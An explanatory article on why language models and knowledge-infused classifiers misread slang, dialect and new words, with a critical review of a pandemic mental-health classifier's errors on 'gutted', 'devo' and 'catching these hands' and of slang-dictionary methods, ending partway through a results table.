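# How language models and knowledge-infused classifiers misread regional slang, dialect and new words

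## How a text classifier handles a word it has rarely seen

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "positive" or "hateful", to a piece of text. Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts among the millions that arrive each day. Health researchers use them to look for signs of depression or drug use in social media posts. Most recent classifiers rest on a language model, a neural network trained to predict words in a very large body of text.

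A dialect, or language variety, is a form of a language that one region or community uses. In *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024) count national, regional and social forms as dialects, and say they differ mainly in spelling, grammar and vocabulary. A speaker from the southern United States might write "I might could help you with that", and a Singaporean might write "Inside tent can not see leh!" The usual tests of English language models consist mostly of Standard American English, so a good score is little evidence that a model would understand either sentence. Slang, the informal words and senses that a particular group uses, adds another difficulty because it changes so fast.

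### Four sources of trouble

Regional words are common in one place and rare elsewhere. Australians say "I'm devo", short for "devastated", but an archive of American news would hardly ever contain the word.

A familiar word can also have a regional or slang sense. "Sick" means ill in most published prose but often means excellent in casual speech. "Gutted" describes a cleaned fish or a burnt-out house throughout the English-speaking world, and in Britain it also means bitterly disappointed.

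The words in a figurative phrase may all be ordinary, but the meaning belongs to the phrase as a whole. In American slang, for example, "catching these hands" is a warning of a fight, and "catching" isn't meant literally.

The last source is the neologism, a recent coinage or an old word that has recently acquired another sense. The COVID-19 pandemic produced many, including "doomscrolling" (compulsive reading of bad news), "quarantini" (a cocktail for lockdown) and "coronasomnia" (pandemic sleeplessness). Khandelwal, Gaur and colleagues (2024) collected these coinages, along with "devo", "gutted" and "catching these hands", while working on social media posts from the pandemic for *A Domain-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Approach for Big Social Data Analysis*.

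The categories overlap, since an old word with a new slang sense is both familiar and new. Separating them is still useful because a model processes an unfamiliar string of letters quite differently from a familiar string with an unfamiliar meaning.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the training cutoff

A language model gets its general knowledge of words in pretraining, a first round of training on a very large body of text. *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), describes the procedure for BERT, a 2018 model that became the base of many classifiers. The training program takes a sentence such as "lunch was delicious", hides a word, and has the network assign each item in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the correct item. A probability of 0.5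 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to lower the penalty. BERT went through about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books roughly forty times. GPT-type models predict the next word instead of a hidden one, but they also learn from the size of their errors.

A model's representation of a word is the sum of many small corrections made during training. A word that occurs five times in the training text takes part in far fewer of these corrections than one that occurs a million times, so the model learns very little about it.

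Fine-tuning is further training, after the initial training, on a smaller set of examples for one task or one language variety. To make a sentiment classifier, developers train the model to reproduce the labels that people have given to a set of texts. This teaches the model the task, but only the vocabulary that appears in those texts. A model can learn what a negative opinion looks like from a few thousand American film reviews even if none of them contains the word "devo".

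The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the pretraining data. BERT's cutoff fell before the pandemic, so its data could not include "coronasomnia". A later cutoff allows the data to include a newer word but does not guarantee enough examples to learn from. Even a century-old regional expression may be almost absent from the training text.

### From letters to tokens

A model does not take in whole words as such. Its unit of input is the token, which may be a word or a fragment of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, give the reason: no list of words is ever complete. The number of distinct words in a collection of text follows approximately the formula

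|V| = kN^β

where N is the length of the text in words, k is a constant, and β often lies around 0.5. At exactly 0.5, four times as much text contains twice as many distinct words, and the growth does not stop. Google's collection of a trillion words of English contains 13 million distinct forms, even after the compilers left out everything that occurred fewer than forty times.

The usual solution is to build a vocabulary of word fragments. In byte-pair encoding, one common method, a program called a tokeniser starts from single letters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy text of six words, "set new new renew reset renew". The pair "n" and "e" occurs four times, so it becomes the unit "ne", which is then joined with "w" to make "new". After eight steps, "new", "renew" and "set" are single units, or tokens, while "reset",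 which occurred only once, is still two, "re" and "set". "Newest", which is not in the text, is split into "new", "e", "s" and "t".

Real tokenisers do the same with tens of thousands of joins, and end up with vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words then get their own token, and the rarer ones are split into pieces. BERT uses a related method and has 30,000 tokens. *We're Calling an Intervention* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2024), a report of controlled experiments on altered English, gives an example in which "coffee" is one token but the misspelling "cofee" becomes "co, fe, e". A human reader barely notices the missing letter, but the model receives three tokens, none of which is the token for "coffee".

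The same thing can happen to any string that was rare when developers built the tokeniser's vocabulary, including typing errors, regional abbreviations and newly coined words. The tokeniser still applies the joins it learned from its original text, in the original order, even if the word has since become common. Developers cannot change those joins without large-scale retraining.

### From tokens to a label

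Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers set during pretraining (768 of them in the standard BERT). Tokens with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The network passes these embeddings through a stack of layers called transformer blocks, twelve in BERT. In each block, a mechanism called attention recomputes every token's embedding as a weighted mixture of information from the tokens around it. The result is a contextual embedding, which represents the token as it is used in that sentence.

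A split word is at a disadvantage from the start. The initial embedding of "coffee" reflects sentences about coffee. The fragment "co" occurs in many unrelated words, so its embedding reflects all of them and has no special link with drinks. Srivastava and Chiang distinguish two effects. Oversegmentation breaks a word into more and shorter tokens than usual. Subword replacement introduces short tokens that can appear in many contexts, with a different meaning in each. To recover the word, the blocks must learn that a particular sequence of three tokens is equivalent to one other token, and they have few chances to learn this when the sequence is rare.

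A rare word can keep a fair part of its meaning when split, as "doomscrolling" would if a tokeniser cut it into "doom", "scroll" and "ing". Splitting "devo" doesn't help in the same way, because its connection with "devastated" comes from Australian habits of abbreviation.

A tokeniser treats a familiar word the same way even when its sense is unfamiliar. "Sick" stays whole and has a well-trained embedding, but that embedding comes mostly from sentences about illness. Older systems stored one embedding per word, so, as Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega (2024) point out in *Contextualized Embeddings and Transformer Networks*, "bank" had the same numbers whether the text concerned loans or rivers. Contextual embeddings separate the two senses because attention lets "loan" or "river" change the result.

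They can separate only what the training text contained, however. A simple program for choosing between senses, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, makes the limit easy to see. The program starts from sentences in which people have marked the sense of each word. For every sense s it averages the n contextual embeddings that belong to it:

v_s = (1/n) Σ v_i

For each new occurrence of the word, the program returns the sense whose average embedding is closest in direction to the new embedding. If the marked sentences use "sick" only to mean "ill" or "disgusted", the program will return one of those two senses for "that guitar solo was sick". It cannot return "excellent" because it has no average for that sense.

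A sentiment classifier has no explicit list of senses, but it similarly relies on context. The words "guitar solo" shift the embedding of "sick", and whether they shift it towards praise depends on how often the pretraining text used "sick" as praise in similar contexts. Short posts such as "I'm gutted" are the hardest because they contain almost no context, so the sense that was most common in the training text is likely to prevail. Classifiers misread figurative phrases such as "catching these hands" in much the same way, because the individual tokens are familiar and their literal combination makes sense.

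The final step turns embeddings into a label. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and after fine-tuning the embedding at that position, h, serves as a summary of the whole. A small added component, the classifier head, multiplies h by a table of weights W to get one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

y = softmax(hW)

With three labels, W has 768 × 3 entries. Suppose a post scores 0.2 for positive, 0.5 for neutral and 2.0 for negative. Softmax raises the constant e to each of these powers and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.12, 0.16 and 0.72, so the program labels the post negative. The three probabilities always add up to one, and the classifier has no output for "this post contains an unfamiliar word". A post whose meaning depends on unknown slang therefore still gets one of the three labels, sometimes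 with a high probability. Larger chat models often work without a classifier head. Users describe the labels in ordinary language and the model writes one as its answer, but it also depends on tokens and embeddings from pretraining.

### Adding outside knowledge

If a model lacks a word, developers can try to supply it. The simplest source is a lexicon, a list of words for some purpose, such as slang names for drugs, with or without definitions. A knowledge base is more structured: experts curate it, and it records concepts and the relations between them. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of a post that mentions persistent sadness and loss of interest. With a suitable knowledge base, a program can connect the post with depression even though it never uses the word. Knowledge infusion means feeding a lexicon or knowledge base into a model's training data, embeddings or input. Researchers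 distinguish three depths of infusion.

Shallow infusion changes the embeddings fed into a network but not the network's design. For instance, developers might train word embeddings on text enriched using a slang list, so that "devo" ends up near "devastated".

Semi-deep infusion brings knowledge into the training itself, through attention or through a constraint that steers the network. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (2021) classes as semi-deep a version of BERT that uses an ontology of drug abuse, a knowledge base of that field's concepts. In *Semi-deep Infusion Learning*, Gaur and Sheth (2026) write that semi-deep methods differ from shallow ones in using the knowledge so that people can inspect the model's workings.

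*Deep Knowledge-Infused Learning* (Gaur and Sheth, 2026) defines deep infusion as coupling a network's internal representations with knowledge graphs, which store knowledge as linked concepts. Deep infusion works across the network's layers, matching knowledge to layers by how abstract it is. Khandelwal and colleagues describe a corrective version that finds where the model misapplies its weights and adjusts them using a human-curated graph. They note as a drawback that it often requires a large language model.

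These definitions differ slightly. *Knowledge-Infused Self Attention Transformers* (2023) classifies infusion only by where it occurs in the model. Shallow infusion alters the internal representations in the first transformer block only. Semi-deep infusion also alters that block's inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that shape how it learns. Deep infusion alters both in every block. Two systems described as "semi-deep" may therefore differ considerably.

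However deeply a method infuses knowledge into a classifier, it can add only what the source contains. A lexicon that lacks "devo" doesn't help the classifier interpret it. An entry for "sick" that lists both senses still leaves the model to choose between them, and "catching these hands" needs an entry for the phrase as well as for its words. New words pose a separate problem because curated knowledge bases are slow to update, as Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge.

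### Precision, recall and F1

To find out whether any of this works, researchers compare a classifier's labels with those that people gave the same texts. Take a collection that contains ten posts by people in distress. A classifier flags eight posts, and six of those eight really are distressed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of distressed posts that the classifier found, 6/10 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

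F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Some researchers multiply the result by 100 and write 67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. For example, a classifier with perfect precision that found only one in ten distressed posts would have an ordinary average of precision and recall of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18.

*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains that accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor measure when the posts of interest are rare. If the ten distressed posts are among a thousand, the classifier above has an accuracy of 99.4 per cent. A program that never flags anything reaches 99.0 per cent but finds none of the distressed posts. When there are several labels, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the unweighted average, called the macro-average,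 so that a common label doesn't outweigh a rare one.

An overall F1 score can still hide errors caused by slang. If all four missed posts were written in Australian English, and the collection contained no other posts from distressed Australians, the overall F1 would still be 0.67 but recall for Australians would be zero. This failure is visible only when each variety is scored separately.

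## A pandemic mental-health classifier that misread "gutted", "devo" and "catching these hands"

Most research on mental health in social media looks back at events long after they happened. At the 2024 IEEE Big Data conference, Khandelwal and colleagues presented a system designed to track depression, addiction and anxiety on Twitter while the COVID-19 pandemic was still under way and people were still inventing words for it. They call the system neurosymbolic because it combines neural networks with knowledge that people have written down as words, concepts and relations. Their error analysis includes three slang phrases that the system misread.

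### A word list that grows

The Twitter collection contains about 12 billion tweets from 14 March 2020 to 31 January 2021, each matching at least one of 77 keywords, such as "covid-19", "fever", "lung" and the drug "ritonavir". Khandelwal and colleagues put Twitter's traffic at roughly 500 million tweets a day, so they had about 7 per cent of all tweets from that period. They added 700,000 news articles and 2.5 million Reddit posts by 268,000 users. Much of this extra text is older than the language they wanted to catch. The posts from Reddit's boards on depression, anxiety and addiction date from 2005 to 2016, and only the "coronavirus" board covers 2019 and 2020. The news articles stop on 29 March 2020.

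The written-down knowledge came mainly from medical sources, including the DSM-5 (the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses), two large medical vocabularies, SNOMED-CT and UMLS, and terms from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Of the specialist sources, only the Drug Abuse Ontology is described as covering slang. Some knowledge also came from general resources such as DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, and ConceptNet, a network of everyday word relations.

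The researchers trained Word2Vec, a small neural network from 2013, on their own text to compare all this material. It learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar embeddings. They chose it over a large language model because they could retrain it with little compute. But it is an older type of system with a single embedding per word, so "gutted" has the same embedding whether it describes a fish or a disappointed football supporter.

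The system's lexicon began as a flat list of terms from the knowledge bases, and the researchers updated it periodically. One program extracted frequent phrases and hashtags from the new text, and another kept those whose embeddings were close to those of terms already on the list. "Coronasomnia", "quarantini", "quaranteam" (the people one isolates with), "virtual happy hour", "PandemicBrain" and "ZoomFatigue" came from Reddit, "#coronapocalypse" from Twitter, and "economic_instability" from news articles.

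The lexicon also determined which tweets the system analyzed. A program measured the cosine similarity between each tweet's embedding and the lexicon's, which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction, and discarded tweets that scored below about 0.6, the 75th percentile in a sample. Filtering against pandemic terms cut the 12 billion tweets to 900 million, and filtering against mental-health and drug terms cut those to 600 million. A distressed post in unfamiliar slang has little similarity to the terms in the lexicon, so it is more likely than a post in medical or standard American English to be discarded before it reaches a classifier.

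### Labels computed from the lexicon

Nobody can label 600 million tweets by hand, so Khandelwal and colleagues had a program compute the labels. For each tweet D and each category S, such as depression, it added three similarity scores:

H^S = H(ng^S, D) + H(LDA^S, D) + H(nLDA^S, D)

The first term measures how well the tweet's phrases match the lexicon's concepts. The other two compare the tweet with topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) found these topics from single words for one term and from phrases for the other. The program divided the total by the highest total in the category, so a tweet with 1.2 in a category whose maximum was 2.0 would get 0.6. These scores supplied the labels for three yes/no tasks, one each for depression, addiction and anxiety.

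Three people checked a sample of 500 posts per category. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72. Kappa is agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the annotators agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement was one half, a kappa of 0.72 means that they agreed on 86 per cent of posts. The paper reports only that the accuracy of the computed labels was "consistent with" this agreement. If that means 86 per cent accuracy, about one label in seven is wrong, and if it means 72 per cent, more than one in four is. Either level may be good enough for training, since a classifier can average out some random mistakes, but not a mistake that the labelling program makes every time a particular word appears.

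### Aligning tweets with medical concepts

A step called semantic encoding and decoding optimization (SEDO) adjusted the Word2Vec tweet embeddings towards the knowledge base before they reached the classifiers.

The idea comes from image recognition. *Semantic Autoencoder for Zero-Shot Learning* (Kodirov, Xiang and Gong, 2017) describes a program designed to recognise kinds of object for which it had no training pictures, much as a child who knows horses can recognise a first zebra from the description "a horse with black and white stripes". The program learned a matrix, a rectangular table of weights, that turned a picture's features into a description. It also had to rebuild the original features from the description using the same weights, which discouraged it from discarding information it would need for unfamiliar objects.

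SEDO replaces pictures with tweets and descriptions with medical concepts. T holds the embeddings of words and phrases from Twitter, M holds the embeddings from the mental-health and drug-abuse knowledge base, and W is the matrix to be learned. The program looks for the W that makes this quantity as small as possible:

E = ‖T − WᵀM‖² + δ‖WT − M‖²

The double bars mean that every entry is squared and the results are added up, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The first part measures how badly the reverse step reconstructs the tweets. The second part measures how far the transformed tweet embeddings, WT, are from the knowledge-base embeddings. The number δ sets how much weight one error gets relative to the other.

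At the minimum, the rate of change of E with respect to W is zero:

−2M(T − WᵀM)ᵀ + 2δ(WT − M)Tᵀ = 0

Multiplying this out, halving it and moving the terms without W to the right gives

(MMᵀ)W + W(δTTᵀ) = (1 + δ)MTᵀ

This is a Sylvester equation, which standard software solves directly. Much of SEDO's appeal is that this one calculation replaces the many small corrections of neural-network training.

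In a one-dimensional example, a phrase from Twitter has the embedding t = 2, a medical concept has m = 1, and δ = 1. The equation becomes W + 4W = 4, so W = 0.8. Multiplying the phrase by 0.8 gives 1.6, which is 0.6 above the concept, and multiplying the concept by 0.8 gives 0.8, which is 1.2 below the phrase. The squared errors add up to 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.80. A W of 0.5 would map the phrase exactly to the concept, but mapping the concept back to the phrase would miss by 1.5, for a total of 2.25. A W of 2 would map the concept back exactly, but the phrase would map to 4 instead of 1, for a total of 9. Raising δ gives more weight to the error in mapping the phrase to the concept, and at δ = 10, W falls to about 0.54.

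The calculation gives the same W whether or not m is the right concept for t. If t stands for "gutted" and m for abdominal pain, W is still 0.8. This problem rarely arises in the image version, because Kodirov and colleagues assume that every training picture comes with its correct description. In SEDO, nobody specifies that "gutted" belongs with disappointment, so that link has to come from the word's position among the Word2Vec embeddings.

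Khandelwal and colleagues describe the matrix as holding weights for about 30,000 phrases. That fits T having one row per phrase and M having one row per concept. W then contains one weight for each concept-phrase pair, and WᵀM rebuilds each phrase as a weighted mixture of medical concepts. A phrase outside the 30,000 would have no weights of its own.

The same research group had already used the technique to match Reddit boards with DSM-5 categories. Gaur, Kursuncu and colleagues (2018) reported in *Let Me Tell You About Your Mental Health!* that it cut the false-alarm rate from 30 to 2.5 per cent compared with a simpler rule-based method.

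### What the F1 scores measure

The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on the adjusted embeddings, using 80 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing. Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and the two balanced versions compensate for how rare relevant posts are. The table gives F1 scores with SEDO and the reported fall when the researchers removed it.

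| Classifier | Depression | Addiction | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 83.8 (−27%) | 81.6 (−25%) | 82.2 (−22%) |
| Random forest | 91.9 (−23%) | 90.2 (−23%) | 91.8 (−21%) |
| Balanced random forest | 92.4 (−29%) | 91.7 (−29%) | 94.1 (−29%) |
| Balanced sub-sample random forest | 93.6 (−28%) | 91.7 (−28%) | 93.7 (−28%) |

The better classifiers therefore reach the advertised score of "above 92" for depression and anxiety, but fall just short for addiction. The falls of 21 to 29 per cent are large. If they are relative, the best depression score would drop from 93.6 to about 67.

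The reported falls can't all be right, though. For the random forest on depression, precision falls by 28 per cent and recall by 26 per cent, but F1 falls by only 23 per cent. F1 always lies between precision and recall, and both started at about 92, so it should have fallen by about as much as they did. Several other rows have the same fault. Perhaps the table supports no more than a fall of roughly a quarter.

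A bigger problem is that the labels and the classifiers relied on the same lexicon. The program that labelled the tweets judged them by their similarity to the lexicon, and SEDO then fed the knowledge behind that lexicon into the classifiers. The paper describes no other source of labels for the 20 per cent of tweets held back for testing. A classifier that knows the lexicon is better at reproducing labels made with it. Suppose a despairing Australian tweets "I'm devo". If the word is missing from the lexicon, the labelling program may mark the tweet irrelevant, and a classifier that does the same is marked correct. Slang errors that the classifier shares with the labelling program therefore don't lower F1, while a classifier that understood the tweet would be marked wrong.

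Tests on outside data avoid much of this problem. Khandelwal and colleagues tested on published collections of hand-labelled tweets about depression, addiction and anxiety. With the SEDO matrix from the pandemic tweets, F1 scores ranged from 72.9 to 84.9. After the researchers re-tuned the matrix on the new phrases, scores rose to between 79.9 and 89.9. The balanced sub-sample forest, for example, went from 84.9 to 89.2 on depression.

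These are respectable results, but scores fell by about ten points from the pandemic test to the outside collections, and the lower scores are a fairer estimate of how the system would do on someone else's data. The researchers did not report scores without SEDO on these collections, so its contribution there is unknown. They also say they re-tuned the matrix on the "new validation dataset" and describe no separate portion held back for scoring, so the scores on the outside collections may be too high.

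A further experiment removed parts of the system one at a time. The reported error rates were:

- 90 per cent on raw text without any knowledge base
- 60 per cent with general knowledge bases
- 35 per cent with medical ones as well
- 20 per cent with a ready-made Word2Vec model
- 8 per cent after fine-tuning the language model on the subject

The order of the results is plausible, but a starting error rate of 90 per cent is very strange. Random guessing on a yes/no task gives an error rate of about 50 per cent, and reversing every answer from a program that is wrong 90 per cent of the time would cut its error rate to 10 per cent, almost as good as the finished system. The researchers may have counted errors only on difficult posts, or only among posts that deserved a flag, but they do not define the rate or give the number of posts behind it. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that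 knowledge bases removed 82 points of error.

In that experiment, the versions with only knowledge bases misclassified "Feeling totally burned out from remote working", and the system got it right once it had a ready-made Word2Vec model. It needed the fine-tuned model to get "Really feeling the blues with all this isolation" right. "Burned out" and "the blues" are figurative, but they are common in American English, so a training set of hundreds of millions of tweets would have contained them many times.

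### Llama, Phi and Mistral, and the case of "doomscrolling"

The researchers also compared their system with three small language models: Llama and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each, and Phi, with 2.7 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.) They ran these models zero-shot, which means that the models received no training examples for the task. The test used 1,000 tweets per category from three periods of the pandemic. The F1 scores were:

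| System | Depression | Addiction | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72.3 | 75.4 | 76.7 |
| Phi | 69.0 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| Mistral | 73.9 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| Neurosymbolic system | 88.8 | 90.2 | 91.9 |

Khandelwal and colleagues call this an "apple-to-apple" comparison because every system saw only the tweet, but only one had trained on labelled pandemic tweets. If the same scoring program produced both the training and test labels, which the paper leaves unclear, that system had also learned the program's criteria for depression. A language model that labelled a borderline post differently from the program would then lose points even if a psychologist agreed with the model.

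Phi may have had an extra disadvantage. The study says that it used "instruct-tuned" versions of all three models, meaning versions trained to follow instructions, but according to *Phi-2*, Microsoft Research's announcement of the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the company had not tuned it this way. The comparison of training times is also odd. It sets the forests' 40 to 55 minutes against more than six to eight hours for a typical large language model on over 500,000 examples, but the language models in the table were not trained for the task.

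The three periods, spread from April 2020 to January 2021, could have shown whether the language models fell further behind as the vocabulary changed, but the researchers reported one score per category instead of one per period. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates nine models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on posts annotated for depressive emotions. It counts adaptability to fast-changing language as an advantage of zero-shot models, because they need no newly labelled data.

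In their error analysis, Khandelwal and colleagues write that Llama and Phi struggled with "doomscrolling" and "quarantini" because these words were absent from the models' training data. They did not test this explanation, which is doubtful because "doomscrolling" was in use by 2018 and common by mid-2020.

The study cites the first LLaMA. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes training data made up of two-thirds web crawls from 2017 to 2020 and smaller shares from other sources, including copies of Wikipedia from June to August 2022, two years after the word had spread. The first LLaMA was a family of base models, so the "instruct-tuned" version in the study could have been Llama 2. The model card in *Llama 2* (2023) gives a pretraining cutoff of September 2022, with some tuning data as recent as July 2023.

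Phi-2 is newer still, with data collected as late as October 2023 (Microsoft, 2025). One of its sources was RefinedWeb, a filtered web collection that covers crawls from 2008 to June 2023, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

The words were therefore very probably available when developers collected the training text, but they may have been too rare in it for the models to learn them well. Microsoft selected web pages for Phi-2 by educational value and added synthetic textbook-style text, and words like "quarantini" rarely appear in textbooks. Rarity would explain the misreadings as well as absence would, but a later cutoff alone would not fix it, and the models would also need more informal text. Other researchers have since directly measured how well models understand such words.

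### "Gutted"

The system misread "I'm totally gutted" as expressing physical discomfort instead of disappointment. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on mainly American sources.

That explanation is reasonable. When each word has one embedding, its most frequent use in the collection dominates, and a medical knowledge base has many more bodily concepts than words for disappointment. A human reader can tell from the subject that "I'm gutted" isn't literal, since a person is tweeting it, but a fixed embedding is the same whatever the subject.

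Lemmatisation, which reduces words to their dictionary form ("running" becomes "run"), may have made things worse. The researchers applied it to the text before training. Depending on its settings, a lemmatiser may turn "gutted" into "gut", a word associated with stomach complaints, which could explain the "physical discomfort" error. The paper doesn't trace the mistake to any one step, so this is a guess, but developers could check it in a few minutes.

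### "Devo"

The second tweet said "I'm devo", and the system processed it as neutral. Here the explanation offered is plain unfamiliarity with the Australian abbreviation.

The string "devo" was probably not new to the classifier. Dictionary.com's entry *devo* lists the Australian adjective beside an abbreviation of "devolution", the transfer of power to regional governments. None of its five example sentences uses the Australian sense, and most are about the American rock band Devo. The study's preprocessing converted all text to lower case, which removed the capital letter that distinguishes the band from the adjective. An embedding built from such text would mostly reflect the band and carry little emotional meaning, which fits the label "neutral".

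"Devo" should be easier to fix than "gutted" in one respect. It has no common everyday sense to compete with, so a dictionary entry linking it to "devastated" could move its embedding a long way. Other researchers have added slang dictionaries to classifiers for this purpose. The automatic updating in this study was unlikely to fix "devo" because it kept only candidates whose embeddings were already close to the lexicon, and the embedding of "devo" was misplaced among rock bands.

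### "Catching these hands"

People typically use "catching these hands" as a threat, as in "say that again and you're catching these hands". Merriam-Webster's entry for *throw hands* defines the related "catch hands" as getting hit, slapped or punched. It traces "throw hands", meaning to fight with one's fists, to African American English, where it has been recorded for as long as fifty years. The system read the tweet as being about physically catching hands.

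American bias in the sources can't fully explain the misreading of "catching these hands", because the phrase is American. It comes from a variety of American English that the mostly medical knowledge bases cover poorly. Preprocessing may again have contributed. It removed very common words, which on most lists include "these", and lemmatisation would reduce the rest to "catch hand". The researchers joined frequent word sequences into single units, so "catch hand" could have had its own embedding if there were enough examples, but the warning tone might still have been lost without "these".

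Newer language models still make literal errors with slang. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, February 2026) tested seven models, the newest from 2025, on filling gaps where slang had been, and their errors included literal substitutes. Given four options, the models chose the right Australian expression 44 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

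### Three errors without a denominator

The researchers don't report how many misread posts they examined, or how many of those contained regional slang. The three examples show that such errors happen, but not what share of the errors slang causes. The researchers also give no count to support their remark that Llama and Phi "face similar issues". They extracted locations, down to state or region, from the tweets and their metadata, so they could have scored British and Australian posts separately, using labels from British and Australian readers.

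The final labels may also not have been wrong. Each classifier outputs only yes or no for depression, addiction or anxiety, so descriptions like "neutral" and "physical discomfort" must come from an earlier stage or from the researchers' reading of the scores. Someone gutted about a lost cup final isn't clinically depressed, so "no" would be the correct label, though reached for the wrong reason. The same goes for a threat to hit somebody. The misreading does harm when the post really is about despair, as when a British user writes "gutted, can't face getting up again".

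### What updating the lexicon achieved

Within one year, the automatic updating collected terms that no medical vocabulary contained, including words for mental strain such as "PandemicBrain" and "coronasomnia". The researchers also tracked how often the new terms appeared per thousand posts, which would let a health agency watch a word such as "ZoomFatigue" spread. It is unclear whether the new entries improved the labels, because no experiment compares the classifiers with and without them. The step-by-step error rates show the effect of changing the knowledge bases and the language model, but not the updating.

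Word2Vec may have been a weak tool for the job. Early in the pandemic, Santosh, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) searched a million tweets for new COVID-19 symptoms. In *Detecting Emerging Symptoms of COVID-19 using Context-based Twitter Embeddings*, they report that Word2Vec and LDA did poorly in their first trials because the similarity between two words stayed the same whatever the context. They switched to BERT, fine-tuned it by having it predict hidden words in text, and started from five tweets in which "cough" clearly meant a symptom. Their program averaged the contextual embeddings of "cough" in those tweets, looked for words used in a similar way, and used the best matches to refine the search.

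Nine of the first ten words the method returned were correct. It picked up headache, chills, sore throat and diarrhoea about a month before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed them. But it returned fragments such as "##raine" for "migraine" and could not extract phrases of several words, so it too would have missed "catching these hands".

Both methods search for words that suit a known topic. Finding old words that have acquired a new sense requires a different search. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) looks for words whose meaning has shifted by comparing embeddings from three months of pandemic tweets with embeddings from before the outbreak. Comparing British and American tweets in the same way might pick out "gutted", whose neighbours should differ between the two countries.

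Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that "our approach cannot respond to regional and cultural slang terms". They recommend a wider variety of language in the sources and dynamic updates to the knowledge bases. The first recommendation fits their three errors better, because updating catches words that suddenly become frequent, as "quarantini" did in 2020. British people used "gutted" at a fairly steady rate long before the pandemic, so a program that looks for sudden changes would miss it.

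## Slang dictionaries and drug word lists against models that read context

The pandemic study recommended a wider variety of language, and a slang dictionary is an obvious source. Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define a word, has more than two million entries. Some developers replace slang with standard English before classifying the text, and others train models on dictionary text. Health researchers often collect every post that contains a word from a lexicon. Developers can also include a definition alongside the post in a large chat model's prompt.

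Replacement is the simplest of these methods. Bhatia, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing Cyberbullying using Natural Language Processing by Understanding Jargon in Social Media*, compiled a list of 406 slang words, and a program replaced each one with its meaning before a classifier checked the post for cyberbullying. They had about 80,000 posts, mostly tweets, and kept a fifth for testing. BERT's F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.72. The precision of their own smaller network rose from 0.76 to 0.84, but its F1 stayed at 0.69, so its recall must have fallen, from about 0.63 to 0.59. With the list, that network wrongly flagged fewer posts but missed more bullying.

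### Training on dictionary examples

A larger experiment a year later, *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022), combined three models with two dictionaries, Urban Dictionary and the much smaller Online Slang Dictionary, and tested the combinations on tweets.

FastText, the oldest of the three designs, gives each word one fixed embedding, as Word2Vec does, but builds it from fragments of the word:

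v_w = Σ z_g

Here z_g is the embedding of a fragment g, a short sequence of letters, and the sum runs over the fragments in the word w. "Wassup" and "wasssup" share several fragments, so their embeddings are similar even if one of them never occurred in training. The second model was BERT. The third was BERTweet, a related model pretrained on about 873 million tweets from 2010 to 2019.

Kolla and colleagues used only the example sentences in the dictionaries, about 4 million from Urban Dictionary and about 12,000 from the Online Slang Dictionary, and left out the definitions. The models could therefore learn which other words a word appears near, but they were not given its definition.

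The researchers trained FastText on these examples and also used them to train a new BERT from scratch. They gave the existing BERTweet only two further passes over the examples, because more passes damaged what it had learned from tweets. To label the tweets, they used a random forest on the FastText embeddings and fine-tuned the other two models directly. The tests covered sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), hate speech against women and immigrants, and offensive language. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then F1.

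| Model | Slang text added | Sentiment | Hate | Offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | none | 0.620 / 0.710 | 0.660 / 0.620 | 0.710 / 0.550 |
| FastText | Urban Dictionary | 0.644 / 0.636 | 0.670 / 0.620 | 0.720 / 0.570 |
| FastText | both dictionaries | 0.650 / 0.642 | 0.710 / 0.680 | 0.710 / 0.540 |
| BERT | none | 0.632 / 0.558 | 0.774 / 0.743 | 0.778 / 0.495 |
| BERT | Urban Dictionary | 0.696 / 0.648 | 0.795 / 0.744 | 0.755 / 0.461 |
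| BERTweet | none | 0.704 / 0.674 | 0.824 / 0.802 | 0.797 / 0.675 |
| BERTweet | both dictionaries | 0.701 / 0.650 | 0.856 / 0.814 | 0.797 / 0.675 |

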